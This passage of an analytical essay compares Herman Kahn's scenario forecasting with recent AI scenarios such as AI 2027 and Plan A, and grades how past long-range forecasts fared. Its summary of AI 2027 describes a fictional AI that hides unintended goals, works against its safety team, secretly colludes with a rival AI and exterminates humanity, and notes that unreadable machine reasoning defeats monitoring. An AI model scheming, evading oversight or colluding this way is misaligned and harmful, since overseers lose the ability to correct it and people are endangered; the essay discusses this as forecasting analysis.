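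Citations are also an incomplete record of Kahn's influence. Pruet and colleagues suggest that the early Cold War may be the closest historical parallel to the arrival of powerful AI. They write about a nation taking another step on "an escalation ladder" but do not mention Kahn, whose 44-rung version made the image famous. His vocabulary is now so common that people can use it without having read his books. Some people close to the field have read them, including Luke Muehlhauser, who evaluated *The Year 2000* for a funder of AI safety research.

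Daniel Kokotajlo worked on scenario planning at OpenAI before AI 2027, so he may well have come across Kahn there. But on a Lawfare podcast he described only "a very small set of people" who think about superintelligence through concrete stories. RAND has now published its own visions of AI futures, in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, but the fact that Kahn worked there sixty years earlier is poor evidence that the report uses his method. AI writers most likely picked up tournaments, games and the general idea of a scenario from the people around them, and rediscovered the long, detailed, dated story because they had a problem much like Kahn's.

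### Did AI 2027 join the stories and the odds again?

AI 2027 combines scenario writing, forecasting and crisis gaming. It is a month-by-month story by people who had competed at forecasting and had watched others play through the crisis it describes, and its stated goal is "predictive accuracy". That puts it closer to Kahn than to the planners who followed Shell, although Kahn had not fully combined the three practices, because he left readers to judge how likely his scenarios were.

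AI 2027 has a related difficulty, because a story has to place an event in one year even when its writers think many years are possible. Kokotajlo and colleagues chose 2027, which they considered the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence when they published. Their median dates, by which they thought its arrival as likely as not, were somewhat later. These dates are consistent with a peak in 2027, because most of the probability can still fall after that year if it declines slowly over the following decades. In November 2025, more than seven months after publication, they added a note to explain this, presumably because readers had taken the date in the story for the forecast.

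The forecasting supports the early part of the scenario better than the later part. The AI Futures Project starts its game in April 2027 because that is the last period that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". After that, governments may consider extreme moves, and the story depends much more on judgement and on what happened in the games.

In AI 2027, Kokotajlo and colleagues combined a narrative with numerical forecasts, but gave up most of the alternative scenarios in doing so. Its two endings start from roughly the same premises, and in both, AI research has already accelerated sharply. The team at least acknowledged this gap by offering $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. The Centre for Future Generations wrote alternative scenarios without assigning them probabilities, although it took some of its numbers from forecasters. It used AI 2027's estimates of computing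 power as a rough ceiling for its own, and both Kokotajlo and Lifland were in its expert group.

The AI Futures Project presents its next large scenario, *AI 2040*, as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project thinks this should happen and is plausible enough to aim for. Berger and de Jouvenel were doing something similar in France while Kahn was at RAND, though the resemblance is probably accidental.

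## How AI 2027 and similar scenarios are written

AI 2027 starts from the present and works forward. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the period up to mid-2025, asked what would happen next, and continued that way until they reached an ending. By their account, they then scrapped the draft and started again, many times, until they had a story they found plausible. When Kahn wrote about a possible war, he knew from the start that the story would end in one, whereas Kokotajlo and colleagues say they weren't aiming at any particular ending. That may be how it felt, but several of them had worked on AI safety before, and their expectations could influence the story at every step.

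### What went into AI 2027

AI 2027 draws on games, trends, comments from more than 100 people, and Kokotajlo's time at OpenAI. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote the text to make it more engaging, and his co-authors credit him with the fun parts. The team published its research separately, in supplements on computing power, when AI would automate coding, how fast progress would go after that, what goals AI systems might develop, and security against theft.

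The supplement on coding shows how a trend became a plot event. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, rates software tasks by how long they take a skilled person. The length of task AI could handle doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024, and every four months after that. Kokotajlo and colleagues reasoned that if the trend kept speeding up, by March 2027 AI systems would succeed 80 per cent of the time at tasks that take a person years. They then allowed for the gap between METR's tidy tasks and real work to get a range of dates for a "superhuman coder", an AI that does any coding job as well as a company's best engineer, but faster and more cheaply.

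In early 2025 the best public model could manage tasks of about fifteen minutes at that level of reliability. Doubling every four months for two years would multiply this by 64, to about sixteen hours. Reaching tasks that take years in that time depends on the doubling itself getting faster.

The notes contain many smaller forecasts that anyone can check, such as a score of 65 per cent by mid-2025 on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks on which a typical skilled person scores about 70. Other figures can hardly have come from a trend. In July 2027, for instance, 25 per cent of Americans approve of the fictional company at the centre of the story and 60 per cent disapprove. Both kinds look equally exact, so readers have to check the notes and supplements to see which are based on research.

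AI 2027 marks where its forecast becomes less certain. Its authors based the story up to the end of 2026 largely on straight-line extrapolation, but had less to go on after that. During 2027, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to beating all humans at everything. That pace was roughly their median guess, but they thought it could plausibly be five times faster or slower, so the same progress might take ten weeks or five years. By October 2027 they are guessing at the strategy of systems cleverer than themselves, which they compare to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. They kept the same level of detail because they thought the project would lose much of its value if they stopped being concrete at that point.

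### The plot, and the step that carries it

OpenBrain, a fictional American company, builds a series of AI systems and uses each one to speed up work on the next. China gathers its best researchers around a company called DeepCent, and in February 2027 its spies steal OpenBrain's Agent-2. A month later OpenBrain has Agent-3, a superhuman coder, and by September it has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human and has goals its makers did not intend. The safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is working against them, a whistleblower leaks their memo to the *New York Times*, and a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using the system. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself, which wins the government's trust and strikes a secret bargain with the leading Chinese AI. The two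 AIs create a joint system that kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 against continuing. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and rebuilds from systems whose reasoning people can read, and humanity survives, though a small group of officials and executives controls the AI.

Nearly everything in AI 2027 after March 2027 depends on AI systems taking over the work of improving AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues measure the resulting speedup with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much progress in a week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier applies only to progress from better methods, which account for about half of AI progress. The rest comes from more computing power, which keeps growing at its normal rate.

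| Date in the story | State of AI research at OpenBrain | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 helps human programmers | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Every researcher manages a team of Agent-2 copies | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 automates coding | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 copies do most of the research | 10 |
| August 2027 | AI systems dominate AI research | 25 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 outperforms every human researcher | 50 |

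If each multiplier holds until the next one in the table, OpenBrain makes about nine years' worth of progress in methods between the start of March and the end of September, and this jump is the discontinuity. Automating coding accounts for only part of it. In March the company runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders at thirty times human speed, yet progress only quadruples, because research also needs experiments, which take computing power, and each additional coder helps less than the one before. The bigger gains come as AI systems learn "research taste", the skill of deciding which experiments are worth running. That skill is harder to train because it takes longer to find out whether a choice was good.

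So a sceptic can accept that AI will write most of the code and still argue that experiments will remain the bottleneck and that the multiplier will stay near 4. With computing power growing as usual, overall AI progress would then run at about two and a half times its normal speed. That would be very fast, but probably too slow for superintelligence to follow the first superhuman coder within nine months, as it does in the story.

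A high multiplier also can't last forever. In the authors' example, the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every year under human researchers. With a multiplier of 100, it would halve every 3.65 days, but progress would reach a ceiling after perhaps five to ten halvings. The scenario therefore requires both fast progress and a ceiling well above human ability.

The race ending also depends on the assumption that in March 2027 OpenBrain lets its systems reason in long strings of numbers instead of English, which makes them more capable but prevents the safety team from reading their thoughts. Kokotajlo and colleagues concede that if AI systems still reasoned in mostly honest English then, people would notice bad goals much more easily and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". The slowdown ending turns out better largely because OpenBrain reverses this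 choice.

The two endings of AI 2027 share almost all of their technology. Superintelligence arrives in December 2027 in the race ending and four months later, in April 2028, in the slowdown. Humanity survives in the slowdown instead of going extinct because two committee members change their votes. This makes the drama easy to follow, but it probably exaggerates how much one meeting could decide. The slowdown ending was written second, to show a more hopeful outcome, but AI 2027 says that neither ending is a recommendation. It supports the committee's decision to slow down but doesn't endorse many of the choices that follow.

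The team hoped both to predict accurately and to start a wide conversation about how to steer towards a good future, which are different but compatible goals. When a reader asked whom the project was trying to reach, the AI Futures Project put being correct first, explaining its ideas engagingly to a wide audience second, and reaching particular powerful groups "maybe third".

### The forerunner: "What 2026 Looks Like"

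Kokotajlo had tried the method alone before. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he posted "What 2026 Looks Like" on the forum LessWrong. He wrote a history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that took the first as given, and so on up to 2026. He aimed for the most realistic detailed path he could think of. Kokotajlo and colleagues call the result a lower-effort scenario that got many things wrong but was surprisingly successful overall.

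Writing one year at a time forces the author to notice consequences. If companies spend $100 million on training a single model in one year, as Kokotajlo expected, the next year's chapter has to describe the products and politics that such spending would bring. But an error in an early year carries into every later one, and the author never goes back to explore the alternatives. The AI 2027 team partly remedied this by throwing away whole drafts and having other people play through the crisis.

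The 2021 story also stops in 2026, before AI takes over AI research. However accurate its forecasts were, they tested the method only along a trend, so they can't show whether it works for the jump that AI 2027 describes.

### Five scenarios chosen to differ

The Centre for Future Generations chose its five scenarios partly for diversity, so that officials could test policies against very different futures and keep those that worked across them. In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) chart the five by how fast AI progresses and how much a single actor dominates its development, and acknowledge that neither dimension is precisely defined.

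Each scenario comes with a list of its assumptions. "Plateau", for instance, assumes that companies run out of high-quality data, that AI agents struggle with long tasks, that businesses adopt the technology slowly and that investors lose patience. A reader who disagrees with a scenario can see which assumption to reject. AI 2027 spreads its equivalent assumptions across the story, notes and supplements, so they take longer to find.

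"Plateau" also differs from AI 2027 in what separates its endings, which is the result of a training run that nobody in the story could have known in advance. In AI 2027 the technology is largely settled by the time the story divides, and only the outcome of a human vote varies. In "Plateau" the leading company, FrontierAI, stakes its future in early 2027 on a training run with five times the computing power of any public model. In one ending the new system is only slightly better, AI shares collapse, and people gradually find good uses for the tools they already have. In the other the run succeeds, a rival publishes a similar model for anyone to download, and by December 2027 outsiders have removed its safeguards and criminals are using it to automate hacking.

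The Centre gave no probabilities, but one of its main conclusions is that futures without major disruption are unlikely. Its staff argue that even today's systems would change work and culture once widely adopted, so the set has no business-as-usual scenario. Kahn and Wiener gave readers a surprise-free projection against which to judge their other futures. The Centre's closest equivalent is "Plateau", but one of its endings includes a worldwide crime wave.

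The UK's Government Office for Science uses a similar design. Its *AI Scenarios 2030* combines six major uncertainties into five contrasting stories. The office left out any action by the British government so that officials could add their own policies and ask what each would change.

### Testing a policy by writing it into a story

The AI Futures Project wants people who propose policies to write more scenarios themselves. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends that they test a proposal by trying to write a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better. If they can't write one, something is wrong with the proposal.

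The case for retraining workers who lose their jobs to AI draws on earlier waves of automation, after which displaced workers found new kinds of work. That comparison starts to fail once a scenario writer has to describe the second year. If AI can do all office work, some of the people affected move to manual jobs, and the writer has to work out how many such jobs there are and how soon AI researchers will automate those too. The project makes a similar complaint about the aim of beating China to advanced AI, quoting the writer Gwern, who asks what the winner would do with a one-year lead. Would it sabotage the Chinese programme, sell it the technology, or simply enjoy the economic growth until China caught up?

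Other proposals work only if someone ignores their own interests. The project suggests asking whether the world in the story is "in equilibrium", meaning that everyone has already taken the actions that serve them best. For example, a country that signs a treaty under pressure will look for ways out of it, and the story has to include them.

The project also caught a mistake this way. In an early version of its next scenario, America and China agreed to pause before either had a superhuman coder. The team then realised that neither side could check whether the other was complying, because much of the necessary technology didn't exist. They added a crash programme to develop it, which changed what they thought governments should do first. This is good evidence that writing a story can expose a gap in a plan, though it comes from people who already believed in the method.

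Passing the test proves much less than failing it. The project compares the test to asking a builder for a blueprint, which can rule out a bad bid but isn't enough to win the contract. A skilled writer can probably find some story in which almost any policy works. The result also depends on the background story. Making AI companies legally liable for harm looks useless in the world of AI 2027, where the decisive events happen inside one company within a few months, but it may help a lot if the main problem is criminals misusing AI. The project accepts this but thinks the exercise at least shows people which future they are arguing about.

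It also lists several drawbacks. A writer can't easily say in a story that America nationalises AI "with 38% probability", so readers can't tell the firm parts from the guesses and may argue over details that don't matter. Writers can also grow too confident, or too attached to one version of the future, which the project considers perhaps the biggest risk.

Some readers objected to the equilibrium test because political leaders often act on ego or whim. The AI Futures Project answered that it doesn't believe the world is in equilibrium. If a plan works only when a major power acts against its incentives, that counts against the plan, unless its author can explain why the power would do so.

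### AI 2040: Plan A

AI Futures Project applied the method at full length in *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026. It lists six authors, four of whom had written AI 2027. The fullest outside account is Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by Scott Alexander, who also wrote some of *Plan A* itself. He says the story starts much like AI 2027, but America then makes only good choices, while all other countries behave naturally, which includes cheating when that benefits them.

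America and China first agree to count and control the world's AI chips. Only a few companies can make advanced chips, and most existing chips sit in data centres too large to hide, so the authors estimate that inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of them. Both countries move these chips to sites where each can monitor how the other uses them. They then let AI improve up to a shared limit, which they raise together until the mid-2030s, when they stop at about the level of the greatest human experts. Guards and monitors keep these AI systems contained while the systems work on making later ones trustworthy. Around 2040 people hand AI systems some powers, such as the final say over nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows.

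The authors had reasons not to choose a much longer delay. Treaties tend to break down. The authors calculate that the 1.5 per cent of chips that inspectors miss could give a cheating government a decisive advantage after somewhat more than a decade. Better chips and methods would also eventually let someone train a dangerous system on a few scattered machines. These arguments support a delay of one or two decades, but the exact date was chosen partly to suit the story. Alexander says superintelligence comes so soon after the handover "just for narrative flow", and that if the AI systems of 2040 wanted until 2100 to be sure it was safe, people should give them the time.

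A recommendation can still contain forecasts. Rodriguez and Cox, in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, report that even in this slowdown the economy roughly doubles every year, and only 8 per cent of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s. They also report that the authors put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5 to 20 per cent, and that Kokotajlo estimates a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe even if it does. Together these figures imply a 4 to 17 per cent chance that the world follows the plan and avoids disaster. In an interview for Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo defended recommending what would be good even to an audience that will probably not listen.

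The plan assumes a wise America, which arguably counts against it by the project's own standard. The assumption is deliberate, but it leaves the plan open to Shuttleworth's complaint about Kahn's limited wars, that possible is not the same as achievable. The choice of what to test also matters. Commenting under the project's announcement of the scenario, one of the first readers objected that it left out an obvious move, an American government takeover of the AI companies.

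### How the designs compare with Kahn's

| Work | Number of worlds | Stated probabilities | Dated quantities | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn | Eight wars; later a baseline with eight variations | Seldom for a scenario | Many in *The Year 2000*, some as ranges | To prepare; sometimes to persuade |
| "What 2026 Looks Like" | One | None for the story as a whole | Some | To predict |
| AI 2027 | One, with two endings | Mostly in the supplements | Many, often by month | To predict |
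| Centre for Future Generations | Five, each with two endings | None | Some | To prepare |
| Plan A | One | 5–20 per cent for something like it | Many | To persuade |

The Centre for Future Generations is closest to Kahn in the number of worlds it describes. The AI Futures Project says it wants to write many scenarios with different starting conditions, but its two large ones start from nearly the same conditions. It is more willing than Kahn was to put odds on what it writes, but those odds are mostly outside the stories, and many more people will remember the 6–4 vote than will look up a distribution of dates.

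AI 2027's monthly dates make it easier to check than any of Kahn's eight wars, but the test is imperfect because the story may affect the events it predicts. Axios reports that Vice President JD Vance read it. If officials act on the warning, as its authors would like, some of the later chapters should become less likely to come true. Plan A is even harder to check. If Washington and Beijing never make a deal, that will fit the low odds its authors gave, but it won't show whether the plan would have worked.

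## How the technology forecasts in The Year 2000 turned out

The deadline for Kahn and Wiener's boldest forecasts passed a quarter of a century ago, so they can now be checked. In *The Year 2000*, they listed a hundred innovations that they called very likely, from business computers to artificial moons for lighting cities at night. In the article version, printed in *Toward the Year 2000*, they went further and wrote that innovation in all hundred areas "will almost certainly occur". They added that each item was important enough to make a significant change by itself.

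The Year 2000 predicted that most people would welcome the first 25 innovations on its list and argue about the next 25, which included new ways of watching and controlling people. It included the other fifty because they were interesting and because they showed that one could fairly easily list a hundred innovations that were both almost certain and very significant, though that ease should probably have been a cause for concern.

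### Eight judges and a five-point scale

*What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports how eight experts from a range of scientific fields, in industry and universities, independently judged the items on the list. They rated each item "Bingo" (a remarkable prediction that had come true, 1 point), "Okay" (a good prediction that had come true, 2), "Not Yet" (3), "Oops" (just wrong, 4) or "What?", as in "What were they thinking?" (5). Items with an average score of 2 or lower counted as accurate, and about 45 per cent of the items met that threshold.

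Muehlhauser lists the items that the panel rated highest and lowest.

| Four best-rated | Four worst-rated |
|---|---|
| Cheap, high-capacity communication, worldwide and local | Human hibernation for months or years |
| Pervasive business use of computers | Nuclear explosives for excavation, mining and generating power |
| Direct satellite broadcasts to home receivers | Cheap and reasonably effective ground-based missile defence |
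| Many uses for lasers and masers, their microwave equivalent | Human hibernation for hours or days |

Two of the four worst forecasts were in Kahn's own field, so knowing the subject did not keep him from forecasting it badly. His 1960 doubts about missile defence were about a massive Soviet attack, so he did not strictly contradict them when he listed a cheap and reasonably effective version seven years later.

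The pass mark is stricter than it looks. If seven judges rated an item "Okay" and the eighth rated it "Not Yet", the average came to 2.125 and the item failed. Without at least one "Bingo" to offset it, a single "Not Yet" could therefore fail a prediction that was accurate but unremarkable. A simple majority vote might have passed more than 45 items.

The judges also differed greatly in how many items they thought had come true. Muehlhauser found that they agreed most about plainly worded items, such as the satellite broadcasts, and least about ambiguous ones. The forecast of "new techniques for keeping physically fit" by 2000 is hard to judge, and it is hard to imagine a world in which it would clearly have failed. Forecasts that include a number can be ambiguous too. Kahn and Wiener expected very small battery-powered televisions for less than $20. That is about $100 in 2000 dollars, so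 the verdict on a $60 pocket set depends on whether the judge adjusts for inflation.

The choice of judge can matter even more than the wording. Admirers of the futurist Ray Kurzweil say 86 per cent of his predictions were accurate, but when the blogger Dan Luu checked the list behind that claim, he put the figure at 7 per cent. Eight independent experts are a better guide than one admirer or one critic, but their figure of 45 per cent is still rough.

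### How sure were Kahn and Wiener?

Whether 45 per cent is a good result depends partly on what Kahn and Wiener expected. They wrote that for each item one could find a responsible opinion that success before 2000 had "a great likelihood", and that they would probably agree with "about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". Muehlhauser takes this to mean they expected 90 to 95 of the hundred innovations to arrive. If so, they were extremely overconfident. He compares them with untrained people answering general-knowledge questions of medium or high difficulty, who tend to be right 70 to 80 per cent of the time when they say they are 90 per cent sure.

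Muehlhauser also considers a milder reading, in which Kahn and Wiener meant only that 90 to 95 of the innovations had a great likelihood of arriving, something like 65 to 90 per cent each. He finds it hard to imagine anyone expecting nine out of ten such radical and specific things to happen. But they were overconfident even on the milder reading, which implies about 60 to 83 successes, assuming they gave no chance to the handful of items they disagreed with.

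Muehlhauser prefers the harsher reading because of a second list that directly follows the hundred innovations. It contains 25 that Kahn and Wiener considered "substantially less likely" and described as "even money bets, give or take a factor of five". That means odds between one to five and five to one, or probabilities between about 17 and 83 per cent. If every item on the first list was more likely than every item on the second, each of the hundred must have had a chance above 83 per cent.

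This inference is reasonable but not certain. One group of inventions can be less likely overall even if its most likely items are more likely than the least likely items in the other group. Kahn and Wiener also used words loosely and may never have settled on a numerical probability. The article that calls the innovations almost certain lists them under a heading that describes them only as "Likely".

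The Brier score shows how much the reading of a forecast matters. It compares the probability given to success with 1 if what was forecast happened and 0 if it didn't, and the probability given to failure with 0 if it happened and 1 if it didn't. The score is the sum of the squares of these two differences. A perfect forecast scores 0, and complete certainty about the wrong outcome scores 2.

If Kahn and Wiener had given every item a 92.5 per cent chance, the middle of their range, each success would score 0.01 and each failure 1.71. With 45 successes and 55 failures, the average would be about 0.95.

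| Probability given to every item | Where the figure comes from | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 92.5 per cent | The middle of "90-95 per cent" | 0.95 |
| 83 per cent | The longest odds-on bet on the second list | 0.79 |
| 65 per cent | The bottom of the milder reading | 0.58 |
| 45 per cent | The share that actually came true | 0.50 |

Someone who answered "fifty-fifty" to all hundred items would have scored 0.50, so on any of these readings Kahn and Wiener did worse than a person who admitted to knowing nothing. The Brier score is a fair measure of their confidence, but it doesn't measure the value of thinking to put satellite television and pocket telephones on the list.

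Kahn and Wiener could evidently tell more promising inventions from less promising ones, but they overestimated the chances of both groups. The 25 less likely items included practical fusion power, room-temperature superconductors, suspended animation and automated highways, none of which had arrived by 2000. At even odds, about twelve of the 25 should have succeeded. The closest to a success was the conception of embryos in the laboratory, which first led to a human birth in 1978, but that item also included nurturing the foetus in the laboratory.

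### Did falling costs make the difference?

Albright's most useful finding is that accuracy differed between fields. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* divides the hundred forecasts into nine groups, including defence, aerospace, materials, health and lifestyle. About 80 per cent of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, and no other group did better than 50 per cent. Computers and communication make up roughly a fifth of the list. If sixteen of those twenty or so forecasts were correct, only 29 of the other eighty were, or about 36 per cent.

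Albright attributes the gap to trends that were already visible in 1967. Computers and communication equipment were steadily becoming more capable and cheaper. Lower costs let more people experiment with the technology, and their experiments led to further improvements that kept the trend going. The best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components that manufacturers can fit on a chip. A forecaster who knew about such a trend only had to ask what people would do with a computer that cost a thousandth as much, and didn't have to foresee any particular invention.

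The worst-rated items fit this explanation fairly well. Nobody had put a person into hibernation for even a day, so there was no rate of progress to project, and success required a breakthrough. Nuclear excavation failed instead because it spread radioactive fallout and the public would not accept it. American engineers had shown in 1962 that a buried hydrogen bomb could dig an enormous crater, but the government gave up the programme in the 1970s.

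Some harmless technologies also lacked demand. The economist John Kay (1998) observes in his column *The future is not what it used to be* that automated grocery and department stores were feasible but people didn't want them. Video calls were also on the list, but when AT&T began selling a videophone service in 1970, hardly anyone bought it. Video calls belong to the successful field, so a strong trend in the underlying technology did not guarantee demand for each product at the price and time it was offered.

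Transport is the hardest case for Albright's explanation because it had clearly been improving, and that wasn't enough to make forecasts accurate. Kay writes that in 1939 most people crossed the Atlantic by ocean liner, and by 1969 they could do it in six hours by jet. In 1999 the flight still took about as long, though the seats were more comfortable. Anyone who had projected the earlier pace of change in transport, materials or drugs would have expected far more progress than occurred, and Kay thinks the Hudson Institute made this mistake.

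Albright's condition that costs must also fall helps explain why supersonic travel did not spread. From the 1970s, Concorde carried passengers across the Atlantic in about three and a half hours, but it burned so much fuel per passenger that only the rich and people on expense accounts could use it. Supersonic flight never became cheap enough to start the cycle of wider use and further improvement. This is much easier to see afterwards, because Albright found the successful field by looking at forecasts that had already succeeded, while a reader in 1967 would have had to know which trends would last.

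Kurzweil's record shows the risk of assuming that technological progress will keep accelerating. In 2001 he wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to life expectancy every year, and he expected the annual gain to exceed a full year within a decade. Luu points out that American life expectancy was then rising by only about 0.2 years per year, and that the growth was roughly linear or slowing. Kurzweil also expected computer performance to grow at an ever faster rate. Semiconductor engineers, who knew what was driving the latest burst of progress and what would soon limit it, widely expected it to be temporary.

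Luu concludes that the better forecasters knew their subjects deeply and learned from earlier mistakes. His evidence is weak because he picked from memory people with good records, and Kahn's record on missile defence is a counterexample. Still, a trend is a good basis for a forecast when someone can explain what drives it and why that should continue.

Even in computing, Kahn and Wiener foresaw what people would do better than what equipment they would use. They expected homes and businesses to rent time on shared machines, but cheap personal computers prevailed. They had hedged, though, by also listing home computers that would communicate with the outside world, and portable devices for communication and computing. It is therefore partly unfair of Kay to say that they missed miniaturisation and expected homes to have terminals connected to a giant central computer.

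### What they expected of machine intelligence

The list of a hundred also contains a forecast about artificial intelligence, though not under that name. Kahn and Wiener expected people to use computers widely for translation, teaching, medical diagnosis and design, and "to some degree, as a general intellectual collaborator". By 2000 engineers routinely used computers for design, but free translation on the web was crude and few doctors consulted a program about a diagnosis. No program could reasonably be called a general collaborator until the chatbots of the 2020s. The words "to some degree" make the verdict debatable, but the forecast was about half right overall, and its most ambitious part came true more than twenty years late.

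Kahn and Wiener thought that by 2000 computers would probably match or surpass some of people's most human-like intellectual abilities, perhaps including creative ones. They considered it an open question whether computers had any inherent limits. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, so they were right if chess counts as one of those abilities, and many people in 1967 would have said it did. Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* describes a belief among early researchers that a machine capable of great chess would have reached the core of human thought, but Deep Blue could do almost nothing except play chess.

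Kahn and Wiener put "true" artificial intelligence among the 25 less likely innovations, which was cautious for the time. American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2001) quotes Marvin Minsky, who led the AI laboratory at MIT, as saying in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem "within a generation". Around the same time, the computer scientist Herbert Simon promised that by 1985 machines would be able to do any work a man could do. According to a later account that Coefficient Giving cites, John McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine in ten years.

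Two outsiders judged the difficulty of true AI better than some of the leading experts, or at least sounded less sure. But their forecast is too wide to deserve much credit. True AI had not arrived by 2000, and their stated range includes both a 17 per cent chance that it would, which gets an excellent Brier score of 0.06, and an 83 per cent chance, which gets a very poor 1.39.

*The Year 2000* measured computer performance by dividing the size of a machine's memory by the time it needed for one addition. It estimated that this figure had risen tenfold every two or three years since the early 1950s. Another 33 years at that rate would multiply it by somewhere between a hundred billion and more than ten thousand trillion, and the book predicted that people would then have to reconsider every existing idea about what computers couldn't do.

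The fastest computer of the mid-1960s, the CDC 6600, did about three million operations a second and had about a megabyte of memory. ASCI White, the fastest in 2000, had about four million times the peak speed and six million times the memory. Multiplying these gives a factor of roughly 25 trillion, well inside the forecast range, if all of ASCI White's 8,192 processors are counted as working at once. With the adding time of a single processor, the factor is below a billion and the forecast fails.

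On the more generous count, Kahn and Wiener's extrapolation held for a third of a century, yet true artificial intelligence still didn't arrive. They knew how fast hardware would improve, but not how much of it a thinking machine would need or what else it would require. A steady trend supported good forecasts of products that people could already describe, such as a cheaper terminal or a faster bank transfer, but was much less useful for predicting when machines' abilities would jump.

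### How the book compares with other long forecasts

Muehlhauser's main reservation about Albright's result is that it has no baseline. Nobody in 1967 asked a panel of experts how likely each of the hundred innovations was, so we can't know which ones seemed obvious at the time. Forty-five correct forecasts would be poor if most informed people could have gotten sixty right, but impressive if they would have gotten only twenty.

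*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) gives a partial answer. Muehlhauser's employer commissioned the study from the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology. Carie Mullins and her colleagues collected forecasts made at least ten years ahead from sixteen documents, and could check 435 of them. They counted a dated forecast as a success if the event occurred within 30 per cent of the forecast period before or after the date. For a forecast made in 1967 about the year 2000, that allows roughly 1990 to 2010. If a forecaster gave a range of dates, Mullins and her colleagues used that range instead.

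Twelve of the 32 forecasts checked from *The Year 2000* succeeded, or 37.5 per cent, which placed the book eighth out of sixteen. With so few forecasts, the result is compatible with an underlying success rate of anywhere from about 23 to 55 per cent. Albright's 45 per cent falls within that range, although he used a different test and selection of forecasts.

| Method, as Mullins classified it | Forecasts checked | Share that succeeded |
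|---|---|---|
| Projecting numerical trends | 80 | 48 per cent |
| Projecting trends without numbers | 37 | 41 per cent |
| Models | 109 | 38 per cent |
| Games and scenarios | 133 | 30 per cent |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16 per cent |

Mullins estimates that random guessing would have succeeded 21 per cent of the time. Forecasts from games and scenarios did better than that, by a margin unlikely to be luck, but significantly worse than projections of numerical trends. This gives Albright's explanation some independent support, since Mullins's analysis covers population, energy and other subjects as well as technology.

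The methods are harder to compare than they appear in the table. Mullins gave most documents a single label, and put *The Year 2000* under games and scenarios even though Kahn and Wiener took many of its figures from extrapolated trends. More than half the forecasts in that category came from *Facing the Future*, a 1979 study for the OECD, which had a success rate of 25 per cent. The methods were also applied to different subjects. Only 18 per cent of all economic forecasts succeeded, compared with 37 per cent for technology and 41 per cent for population, and more than half of the economic forecasts came from games and scenarios. A method used mostly on difficult questions will have a lower success rate even if it is as good as the others.

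Surprisingly, long-range forecasts succeeded about as often as short-range ones. The success rate was 34 per cent for forecasts ten years ahead and 37 per cent for those more than twenty years ahead. This may be partly because the scoring rule allowed three years of error either way on a ten-year forecast but nine years on a thirty-year one.

Mullins and her colleagues judged some forecasts specific enough to assess but left more than 40 per cent of these unchecked, usually for lack of time or good data. The success rates they report therefore describe the forecasts that were easiest to verify. About two-fifths of the 32 forecasts from *The Year 2000* still needed a moderate or large amount of interpretation.

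The closest contemporary comparison for *The Year 2000* is the 1964 RAND study that supplied the expert-opinion figures. Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer, one of the inventors of Delphi, put questions about the distant future to panels of specialists. Of the 61 forecasts Mullins checked from their report, 11 succeeded, or about 18 per cent, less than half the rate for *The Year 2000*. The predicted events that did happen came on average six years earlier than predicted, so the experts were not simply too optimistic about dates, although that average leaves out everything that never happened. The RAND panels also answered different questions from Kahn and Wiener, who chose their own and so could stay with the trends they trusted.

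## How AI scenarios have fared so far

Kahn died in 1983, seventeen years before most of the forecasts in *The Year 2000* came due. AI 2027 puts a date on almost everything in its story, so its authors could start grading their forecasts after ten months. Most of the forecasts that can be checked so far are for 2025 and 2026, which the scenario based largely on straight-line extrapolation. In November 2026, some evidence also emerged about the use of AI to speed up AI research, the step that the rest of the story depends on.

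### Measuring the speed of a story

Albright and Mullins counted how many of Kahn's forecasts came true. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project instead estimated how quickly real events were following its scenario. A "pace of progress" of 1 means events match the scenario's schedule, and 0.5 means they are taking twice as long.

AI 2027 predicted that the leading AI company's value would reach $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April and $500 billion by October, so the rise took about six months instead of two, roughly a third of the predicted pace. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. Progress fell furthest short of the scenario on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI systems fix real software faults. AI 2027 predicted that the best score would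 rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5. Forecasters who hadn't written scenarios were also too optimistic about this test.

From these figures, the project concluded in February 2026 that progress was running at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. Seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power, so the team averaged within each category and then across categories, which gave results between 58 and 66 per cent. Counting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent. The team had a good reason for using the less flattering method, but the fifteen predictions don't support a precise verdict because the result can range from 58 to 84 per cent depending on how they are averaged.

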